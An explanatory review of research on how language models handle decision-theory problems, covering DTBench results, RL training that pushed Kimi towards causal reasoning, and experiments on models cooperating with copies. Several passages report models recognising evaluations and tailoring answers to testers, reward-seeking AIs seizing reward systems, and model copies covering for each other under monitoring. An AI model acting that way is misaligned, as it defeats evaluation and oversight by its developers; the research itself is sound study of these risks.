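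In the same conversations, the tester asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen3-Max declined to answer because the question asked for its "personal" answer. The other six said they would smoke, all but Kimi with high confidence. Yudkowsky proposed the combination of taking one box and smoking as a sign of FDT. But the two problems are the most famous in the field, and a model that has read about them can repeat the popular answers without following any theory. The tester also took few samples, and used two of the models through a personal account whose saved preferences might have affected the answers. DTBench is better evidence because it has many questions, most of them original.

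### Why do more capable models reject CDT?

In August 2026 the DTBench team reported an unusually close relationship among Anthropic's models between capability and rejecting CDT's answers. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a line. Among OpenAI's models it was much weaker. The team found similar differences when it replaced the DTBench capability score with the release date or with scores from TextArena, a more general measure of ability:

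| Correlation between rejecting CDT and... | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena score | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models) | 0.45 |

Based on the squares of these correlations, capability statistically accounts for about 94% of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models and 30% among OpenAI's. The correlation was 0.80 across all developers and 0.78 without Anthropic's models, so the trend isn't confined to Anthropic.

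For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitudes as well as capability does. The trend could therefore come from anything that changed steadily between releases, including the training text or the way Anthropic shapes the model's character. The DTBench team says the cause is unclear.

#### Better reasoning

The simplest explanation is that CDT gives bad advice in these problems and better reasoners are more likely to notice. The same model agreed more with EDT when it reasoned for longer, which supports this explanation.

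The DTBench team also tested whether all models lean towards EDT equally, with weaker ones just making more mistakes when working out which answer fits that leaning. They grouped capability and attitude questions about the same scenario, and found that a model's overall capability still helped predict its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario. So the leaning itself seems to grow with capability.

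This doesn't show that the models are right. Decision theorists are *more* likely than other philosophers to favour taking two boxes, and they presumably understand the arguments better than most. Someone who already rejects CDT will see the trend as models becoming less confused, while a causal theorist could see it as a bias that grows with a model's other abilities.

#### Text from LessWrong

Models' training data clearly includes LessWrong, the forum where UDT and TDT began. In the 2025 survey, some models called Newcomb's predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong but unusual among philosophers. FDT has only a small academic literature, so a model that raises it unprompted in most of its transcripts very probably learned about it from LessWrong or writing influenced by LessWrong.

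But a model can read the forum's arguments without accepting them. One DTBench question mentions a 2013 survey in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users, then asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or with CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi K2.6 chose CDT in 118 of 997 samples before any extra training. In just over half of those, it criticized LessWrong in hostile terms, in one case calling it "a hive mind".

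Training on forum text explains why models know FDT and describe the problems as they do. It explains less well why their attitudes track capability so closely, since weaker models also learned from large amounts of internet text. Forum text and capability may both contribute, with models learning the arguments from the text but only capable models being able to apply them to questions they haven't seen before.

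The models may not have reached their views independently. One reader of the August results suggested that other companies train their models on Claude's answers. If so, Claude's views could spread to those models, and agreement between different developers' models would be weaker evidence that good reasoning leads to these conclusions.

#### Giving the expected answer

A model may also give the answer it thinks someone wants. Chi Nguyen, another member of the DTBench team, suggested that Claude models may be predicting what Anthropic would like them to think. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but a questionnaire on philosophical positions shows that deference can change a model's answer. Claude Fable took two boxes by default, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position.

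This result is hard to reconcile with the 100 out of 100 samples in which Fable 5 preferred FDT, which recommends taking one box. Most likely, the questionnaire's wording made Fable report what philosophers think, and its answers to attitude questions depend on whose opinion it takes the question to be about. Deference to philosophers pushed it towards CDT here, so that can't explain the trend away from CDT, though deference to Anthropic or LessWrong still could.

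#### Awareness of being tested

Mythos 5's remark about the expected answer to XOR blackmail shows that it could recognize a test and guess how its answer would be marked. In a game against a copy of itself, Kimi similarly wrote that many such puzzles are designed to elicit cooperation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated and didn't always mention it, so reading transcripts won't reveal every case.

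Knowing that it is being tested changes a model's answer only if the model also has an idea of which answer the tester wants. More capable models are better at guessing this, and longer reasoning gives them more time to do it, so such guessing could explain both the correlation with capability and the effect of effort. We therefore can't tell from either result how much of the trend comes from better reasoning about decisions and how much from better guesses about what the tester wants.

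Problems that a model doesn't recognize are more useful for telling these apart. In the informal survey, the tester named the smoking lesion problem, and Claude Opus 4.5 said it would smoke. Its successor, Opus 4.7, chose the equivalent of not smoking in Cooper's question, which has the same structure. The comparison involves only one such question and two different models, but the result is what one would expect if models partly rely on remembering the answers to famous problems.

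## What kind of decision-making does training reward, and can developers steer it?

Training can push a model towards causal decision theory (CDT) even when every copy of the model would do better by following another theory. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and software adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The software normally credits each attempt only with its own score, so when a model plays against copies of itself, training can reinforce attempts that score higher at the other copies' expense.

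### The best policy and the best sample

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose that one instance cooperates with probability *p* and its twin with probability *q*. With the payoffs used earlier, the first instance expects this many points:

pq − p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2q − p

An instance that cooperates loses one point and gives its twin two. Instances with the same weights and prompt cooperate at the same rate *p*, so each scores *p* points on average, and their best shared policy is always to cooperate. But if the twin's rate *q* stays fixed, an instance scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever *q* is.

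Reinforcement learning that credits samples separately measures the second effect. Suppose the software draws 16 samples for one prompt, of which 8 cooperate, and grades each by its average result against the other 15:

- A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07
- A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The average grade is 0.5. Training makes samples graded above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so the model learns to defect. With these payoffs, the average grade always equals the share of samples that cooperate, so training lowers the average it is supposed to raise. Once all 16 samples defect, they all get 0.

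Training would also stop if all 16 cooperated, because every grade would equal the average, leaving nothing to reinforce. But this state is unstable. If a model cooperates 99% of the time, about 15% of groups will contain at least one defector, and training will reinforce defection because it earns the highest grade in those groups.

The grades reward defecting regardless of the reasoning behind it, and EDT can lead to defection as well as CDT. An EDT agent that knows its own cooperation rate defects. So does one that considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Cooperating would raise its estimate of the twin's cooperation rate to 2/3, making cooperation worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, while defecting would lower the estimate to 1/3, making defection worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Finding out which reasoning a model learns requires an experiment.

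### Training Kimi to defect

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported applying this grading method to Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote 32 one-round games in which Kimi faced another instance with the same weights and prompt. In one game, two stalls at a fair each keep the standard price or cut it. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts avoid words like "prisoner", "cooperate" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognized the prisoner's dilemma. Kimi produced 16 samples per prompt at each of 70 training steps, or about 36,000 in total. Its behaviour had stopped changing by the last step.

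In the published examples, Kimi went back and forth for a long time at the first step of the stall game, then held its price because an identical instance would make the same choice. At the last step, it still noticed that the other vendor was identical, but it argued that slashing its price pays more whatever the other vendor does, and that it couldn't influence the other vendor's choice because both were choosing simultaneously.

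Kimi's stated views moved in the same direction:

- When the researchers asked it which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before.
- On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.
- Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. Afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples.

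Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against a copy. Of the rest, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if others join in) and 3 were abstract. So the training affected answers to problems quite unlike the games. Kimi still got just under 90% of the capability questions right, so the change is unlikely to be just a loss of knowledge about what the theories recommend.

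The change varied by question, though. When the researchers asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. Kimi often reasoned its way back to the view that cooperation is rational. On the question about the 2013 LessWrong survey, it chose CDT 12% of the time before training and 25% after, a smaller increase than on the open question.

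Kimi may have learned to reason causally, or it may have learned to defect and then favoured the theory that people associate with defecting. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A few of the prompts also stated that Kimi's choice had no causal effect on the other instance's, which is close to the argument for CDT.

Half of the prompts complicate this further, because they paid 10 points, instead of 2, for defecting against a cooperator. In those games, always cooperating is not the best shared policy. If each instance cooperates with probability *p*, its expected score is p² + 9p(1 − p) = 9p − 8p² points, which is highest when *p* is 9/16, or about 56%. A model that began by cooperating more often than that would have improved its policy by defecting somewhat more. But the grades favour defection at every value of *p*, so they would still reward defecting more once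 cooperation had fallen to 56%.

The researchers say their result shows only that the effect is possible. They think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. Other training with several agents could create similar pressure. It would probably be weaker and noisier, but there might be far more of it. The researchers have no good estimate of the total effect, and they acknowledge that later training could easily reverse it.

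### Learning from an environment that knows the policy

There were mathematical reasons to expect this. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. In the paper's example, a self-driving car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat the car the same either way, and careful driving looks better. But once such cars are common and known to be careful, drivers start cutting them off. The daily trials measured only the effect of careful actions, so they didn't measure how drivers respond to a known policy of being careful.

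In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will take one box but can't foresee the particular random draw. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The whole policy is worth

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so always taking one box is best and pays 10. But an agent that tries both acts and keeps a record of what each has paid will find that two-boxing pays 5 more at every value of *p*. If it settles anywhere, it settles on taking both boxes, which pays 5.

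Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this for "value-based" learners, which estimate how much reward each act brings and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner explores enough, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that chooses only acts that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are those that neither player would gain by abandoning alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to always defect.

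Sometimes the ratifiable policy is also the best one. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, playing each move a third of the time. But in the Damascus problem, a learner that nearly always goes to its current favourite city never settles on one, because Death waits in whichever city it favours.

These proofs don't directly cover language models, whose developers usually adjust the probabilities of answers without first estimating a value for each act. The calculation for twins shows that this kind of training can create the same pressure. The proofs also depend on exploration, because a learner that has stopped trying two-boxing can keep taking one box forever. Similarly, if Kimi had never defected, the grader would have had no defections to reinforce.

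### When training selects the best policy

The outcome changes if the predictor foresees each act and not just the probabilities. If it is right about 99% of individual choices, samples that take one box earn far more on average than samples that take both, so ordinary training teaches one-boxing. Bell and colleagues call this version a standard learning problem but consider their own more realistic for AI. Programs can act at least pseudo-randomly, and someone with the source code may know the probability of each action without knowing which one the program will take.

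In an early experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen found that simple learning agents learned the choice with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. They concluded that what a designer rewards, and how, matters most in shaping the agent's decision.

The twin game shows how much depends on such details. If the software gave both instances the same random numbers, their answers would always match, so cooperators would score 1 and defectors 0. Sharing the credit also works. Suppose each sample receives its twin's points as well as its own:

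| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Defect | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Cooperating now scores one point more than defecting whatever the twin does, so training moves the model towards the best shared policy. A developer could also train several versions of a model, let each play against copies of itself, and keep the version with the highest average score. A version that cooperates 90% of the time averages 0.9 and beats one that cooperates half the time. In each of these cases, training selects the policy that a UDT agent would have chosen in advance.

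Counterfactual mugging is harder to handle this way. If a model pays on tails with probability *p*, its policy has an expected value of $4,950 × *p* before the toss. But when the coin lands tails in training, samples that pay lose $100, and when it lands heads, the model makes no choice that the software could reinforce. So the model learns to refuse. To teach it to pay, the software would have to credit answers given on tails with money won on heads. For example, Omega could make its prediction by running the model on the tails prompt, and the software could reinforce that run according to the prize. This training would favour paying, but only because someone had already worked out which runs to credit with the prize.

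Another approach is to build the comparison of policies into the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does this for small Newcomb-like problems. Its agents consider a range of possible worlds and plan for the lowest expected reward across them.

### Scoring the act or scoring the outcome

Many developers have a human or automated judge score a model's answer instead of waiting to see its consequences. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory this produces. He considers an agent that seeks the highest score from an overseer, who scores the agent's act by estimating how much utility it achieved. The agent and the overseer might each use either EDT's formula or CDT's.

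Suppose that the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, an overseer that uses EDT will score one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. The act causes the score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. An overseer that uses CDT will score two-boxing 1,000 higher, and even an EDT agent will then take both. But if the overseer sees how much money the agent received, it simply scores the money, and the agent's own theory determines the choice:

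| | Overseer sees only the act | Overseer sees the money |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, EDT overseer | One box | Two boxes |
| EDT agent, CDT overseer | Two boxes | One box |

Once the agent has acted, causal theorists agree that a two-boxer has probably won only $1,000, so EDT's formula gives the most accurate estimate. An overseer who believes in CDT therefore has to give less accurate scores to make the agent take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

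Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's judgment to prevail should have the overseer score acts before seeing their results, although this may slow learning. In the Kimi experiment, each sample's grade came from the points it won. An overseer who judged only the choice, and treated it as evidence of what every instance would do, would have scored cooperation at about 1 and defection at about 0.

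His analysis assumes the agent already has a decision theory and a model of the world, and covers only single decisions. He left open which theory, if any, describes what modern learning algorithms produce.

### Would a reward-seeking model follow CDT?

A model might come to pursue its score as a goal. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, which it defines as a model representing its grader and adjusting its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If such a model plays the twin prisoner's dilemma in training, its twin's points go to a different sample and don't help it. It could still cooperate because its own choice is evidence of what its twin will choose, but samples that cooperate for this reason score below their group's average, so training would tend to remove that way of reasoning. The model could then carry its causal reasoning into situations nothing like its training.

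Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has argued that reward-seeking models will probably behave as CDT recommends. In Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), he applies the idea to an AI that chooses each action only for that action's own reward. Suppose such an AI could seize control of the reward system through a series of actions. The earlier actions are risky, and their reward depends on the AI choosing to grant it later. But when that time comes, the AI is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker in the city, since it already has what it wanted. Mallen writes that, in theory, reinforcement learning selects for CDT agents, which wouldn't reward the earlier actions. An AI that foresaw this would have no reason to take them.

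Mallen does not find this very reassuring, because an AI that already controlled the rewards would give up almost nothing by compensating the others. Even a slight concern for the other actions, or a habit of accepting deals that help others a lot while sacrificing little, could be enough to sustain the scheme.

He also describes a less cooperative possibility, an AI that wants to score higher than the other samples drawn for the same prompt. This AI would want its twin to lose, whereas a CDT agent is indifferent to its twin's losses. Training that compares each sample with its group reinforces a sample that sabotages the others.

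The evidence that training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, favoured different behaviour. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If researchers applied it to causal reasoning, they could test this argument without first establishing that a model seeks reward.

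### Ways to steer a model

Developers could remove the pressure by changing how the software assigns credit, but they may not notice that their training contains a Newcomb-like problem. The Kimi researchers therefore also consider ways to make a model resist the pressure.

One option is inoculation prompting, which Mallen and his co-authors discussed in an October 2025 post. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model learns to behave this way only when told to. For the twin games, the instruction would be to reason according to CDT. This could backfire if the instruction leads to more causal reasoning during training, training reinforces that reasoning, and some of it persists once the instruction is gone.

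Alternatively, developers could teach the model to ask which policy it would selfishly want every instance in its situation to follow, and then follow it. In the original game this model always cooperates, so the grader never sees a defection. But suppose that defecting against a cooperator scores 4 points instead of 2. If every instance cooperates with probability p, each one's expected score is p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − 2p², so the best policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. Language models are poor at randomizing on purpose, and the researchers think teaching them to do it well could be dangerous. Every defection would also score above average, so training would gradually distort the model's reasoning until it always defected.

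The researchers suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers. This helps only as long as the model follows the numbers. A sample in which the model drew "cooperate" but defected would get a better grade than one in which it cooperated, so training would reinforce ignoring the numbers.

Developers could also train a model's attitudes directly, for example by rewarding it for endorsing a particular theory and explaining why. In the Kimi experiment, attitudes changed within 70 steps, but the training targeted behaviour and the stated views changed as a result. Training the views might not change the behaviour. Kimi's contradictory answers about whether cooperation is irrational also suggest that a model can learn to express a view when asked one way but not when asked another.

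#### Policy-level advice in Claude's constitution

Anthropic already gives its models some advice about choosing policies. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. It says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It also notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes add up.

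This resembles UDT but usually doesn't require it. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question. An answer is worth 1 to each of 999 of them, and the last person will use it to do 5,000 worth of harm. A policy of answering is worth 999 − 5,000 = −4,001, so Claude should refuse. A CDT agent that considers a single message, and gives it a 0.1% chance of coming from the dangerous person, expects a value of about −4 from answering, so it refuses too.

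The two ways of thinking lead to different choices when people react to the policy, as the drivers do in Bell and colleagues' example. Suppose that the harm is only 500, but that a known policy of answering would raise the number of senders with bad intentions from 1 in 1,000 to 20. Answering is then worth 980 − 10,000 = −9,020 per thousand messages. While Claude refuses, only 1 sender in 1,000 is dangerous, and answering any single message has an expected value of about +0.5. An agent that judges each message separately would therefore start answering and attract the other 19, while an agent that compares policies would keep refusing. Anthropic presents the advice as a practical exercise and doesn't ask Claude to adopt a decision theory, so it is unclear whether Claude would apply the same reasoning to a game against its own copies.

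### Should developers choose a theory for a model?

Developers might steer models away from CDT because CDT agents can miss benefits that depend on correlated choices. The Kimi researchers worry that CDT agents inside a company might be more likely to fight turf wars, which could weaken the company's security. They also think CDT leaves out mechanisms that could matter for avoiding the worst futures and reaching the best ones.

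The same ability to cooperate without contact is dangerous in models that want to escape human control. It could help copies of a model cover for each other when one monitors another, as Anthropic has warned. The Kimi researchers note that CDT might make some takeover strategies harder. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a monitor that cares only about its own reward has little reason to hide another instance's misbehaviour, as long as it expects developers to reward it for reporting. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes an agent that reasons causally but assumes that its acts can't influence any other agent's decisions. It would see nothing to gain from deceiving people, but it would also be bad at tasks that require working with them.

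Developers also don't know which theory is correct. FDT still lacks a general account of what depends on a decision, and an updateless model might get into commitment races. Oesterheld adds that the best theory for an AI might differ from the best theory for people, and that developers could let the AI revise its own. If developers train a model to endorse FDT, its endorsement is also no longer evidence of whether careful reasoning leads to FDT.

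Even if developers don't choose a decision theory for a model, training with several agents may push it towards CDT. The case for preventing accidental changes is stronger than the case for choosing a theory, because it doesn't depend on knowing which theory is right. A developer could start by asking a model the same attitude questions before and after each stage of multi-agent training, as the Kimi researchers did.

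## Do language models cooperate with copies of themselves as the theories predict?

Many models that defect against an unknown player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate when told that the other player reasons as they do. Some also cooperate because of a similarity score based on coin tosses, though no decision theory recommends cooperating for that reason. The theories' clearest result is about simpler programs that can read each other's source code.

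### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two people each write a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's code before it moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs such that neither person could do better by changing only their own program.

CliqueBot, the simplest cooperative example, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Running the opponent's code to predict its move fails when both programs try it, because each simulation has to contain another, without end.

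*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more robust program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other and mutual defection seems equally possible. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ again mean "has a proof in PA".

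1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates. So PA proves □A → B.
2. For the same reason, PA proves □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each half. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, FairBot's opponent can therefore get at most 1. Another FairBot gets 1, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* notes, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

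The result requires that the programs see each other's real code, use sound axioms and search far enough to find the proofs. They needn't share a programming language or even axioms. The result also depends on FairBot looking for a proof of cooperation. A program that instead cooperated unless it found a proof of defection would defect against its copy, by the same four steps.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up a point it could have gained by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

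None of this requires UDT or FDT. The person choosing which program to submit could follow CDT, because the submitted code causally affects what the other program does. This relates to the theories because the programs cooperate by reasoning about each other. Barasz and colleagues see their result as support for some of the intuitions behind "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's term for the idea that rational players in the same position should cooperate because they will reason alike.

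### Models that write programs

Programs that analyse other programs are hard to write by hand. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which this analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Language models are better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

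They then had instances of Kimi K2 write programs to play ten-round games on their behalf. Each instance rewrote its program about ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous version. Instances told to deceive where useful tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

This is weak evidence about FairBot's kind of reasoning, because repeated games already reward ordinary reciprocity. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that training data contains a lot about tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, so they also used a less familiar game in which players collect coins on a grid. They found similar patterns.

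A model is also different from the programs it writes. Nobody can prove from a model's weights what it will do, so FairBot's guarantee doesn't cover choices a model makes directly. For those choices, a player needs other evidence about how its partner decides.

### Similarity scores

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies players who can't read each other's code and learn only a number that measures how different their policies are. Cooperating when the number is small can be an equilibrium, because a player that switched to a policy of defecting would raise the number and lose its partner's cooperation.

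In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tried a similar idea on nine language models. They told each model to maximize its own points in a single prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave a percentage for how similarly the two players "reason and come to conclusions when facing the same strategic problem", and said that each was independently trying to maximize its own points. The payoffs were those used earlier for the twins, plus one point each. The researchers varied the percentage from 0% to 100% and took ten samples at each step.

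When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had likewise found that recent models consistently defect in one-round dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. With a score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
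- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rose.

In many transcripts, the model treated the score *s* as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. This agrees with the earlier threshold of 75% for twins, because a player that copies you half the time and tosses a coin the rest of the time will match you 75% of the time. In a few transcripts, the model instead assumed that a player who didn't match would do the opposite, which raises the threshold for *s* to 75%.

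Changing the payoffs is a better test than reading transcripts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of having a cooperative partner, the calculated threshold fell to 20% in one version and 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly always once the score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't move the threshold, and it barely changed the models' choices. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at 50%.

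The calculation predicts less well in other settings. In a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, the threshold is again 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Wording also mattered: when the prompt gave the players' percentage *difference* instead, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero.

The transcripts of the models that defected contain the standard causal argument. In Haiku's transcript at 100% similarity, the argument is that defecting is the dominant choice for both players and that both reason identically, so both will defect. The argument is consistent, and its prediction is correct for two such players.

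### Scores that mean nothing

Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included personality tests, moral dilemmas, questions from DTBench and the models' answers to this same game. In two control conditions, the score compared sequences of die rolls or coin tosses unrelated to either player.

The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Haiku cooperated even when it came from random sequences. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated such a score as noise, and when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. In the earlier experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had also sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

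Defection was nearly universal without a score, so unconditional kindness can't explain why most of the models cooperated when they were given one. The results with random scores are evidence against careful evidential reasoning in Gemini and Haiku. Under EDT, a similarity matters only if it is evidence about the other player's choice, and matching coin tosses are not. The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the score's source was, so they had less reason to assume that a score mattered just because it was included. If a model cooperates because of random scores, anyone able to insert a false score into its prompt could get it to cooperate and then defect against it.

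Finally, the researchers had the five models play one another using measured scores, such as how often two models gave the same answers. When the scores came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, agreement was low and the players nearly always defected. Their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. With scores from moral dilemmas, the average was 1.73.

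For the other measure, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity for itself. The models rated one another as highly similar even on the hard exam, and the average payoff on that exam rose to 1.62. But the five models included GPT-5.4 mini, which defects against everyone, so a high similarity rating sometimes failed to predict what a partner would do.

### Telling a model that it is playing itself

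Some researchers have told models directly that the other player is a copy, rather than implying it with a similarity score of 100%. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a 20-round game in which each player receives 10 points per round and puts some of them into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it evenly. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 to the contributor, but if both players always contribute the same amount, each point returns 1.6.

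The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that its opponent was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing against itself. Contributions differed by up to four points between the two conditions. Apart from Llama, models told to be selfish tended to contribute more to a supposed copy, as reasoning from correlation predicts. Models told to prioritize the common good tended to contribute less.

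Correlation can't easily explain the second result. Every point contributed adds 0.6 to the players' combined total whatever the other player does, so a model that maximizes only the total should contribute everything, whoever it plays. Long and Teplica suspect that the models became wary of an opponent with the same abilities, but the models rarely mentioned playing against themselves. The pattern also depended on the prompt. After the researchers reworded it and stopped asking for reasoning, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 mostly contributed less when told they were playing copies of themselves, whatever their other instructions.

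Long and Teplica also had four real instances of the same model play together. When told about the copies, Sonnet 4 with the common-good prompt now contributed up to 2.5 points *more*, as did Qwen3 with the selfish prompt. Sonnet 4 with the selfish prompt showed no significant difference, and GPT-4o showed no significant differences under the prompts tested. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The results don't support any one explanation.

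*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, reports a larger experiment that separated the effect of facing a copy from the effect of facing a player whose choices are correlated with the model's own. Across more than 200,000 decisions, seven frontier models cooperated as much with correlated strangers as with correlated copies. Their apparent loyalty to copies was therefore an inference about how the other player would choose. The models still differed greatly, and instructions to be "rational" made some cooperate more and others less.

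### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a theoretical reason to expect this behaviour. It describes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Such an agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, but it is unsure what kind of agent it is. It therefore reasons as EDT recommends, treating its own choice to cooperate as evidence that it lives in a universe where agents like it cooperate.

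The agent can expect others to be similar to it without being told, because its prior gives more probability to universes with short descriptions, and two agents that run similar programs take less space to describe than two unrelated ones. If the prior gives some probability to the true universe, the agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each does what is best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how other agents' choices vary with its own.

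These beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but an agent that has settled on defecting gets no evidence about what would follow if it cooperated. This is the same difficulty as in the five-and-ten problem. Twins can cooperate with each other in this theory, but whether they do depends on what they believe about choices they don't make.

Language models also learn to predict actions and observations together, so the same research group proposed the theory as an account of them. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (August 2026), Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues reported that model agents that plan optimally settle consistently into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues reconcile this with the finding that recent models defect in one-round games by pointing out that the cooperating agents could see a record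 of earlier play, from which they could infer how similar they were.

When agents have a record of playing each other, their cooperation can also have a causal explanation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, start from the finding that agents can come to cooperate if they consider how their partners learn and try to shape that learning. A CDT agent could do this too, since its present move affects its partner's later ones. Meulemans and colleagues also used records in which the two agents had each played the same third parties but not each other. Cooperation there is better evidence for reasoning from similarity, because neither agent has had a chance to influence the other.

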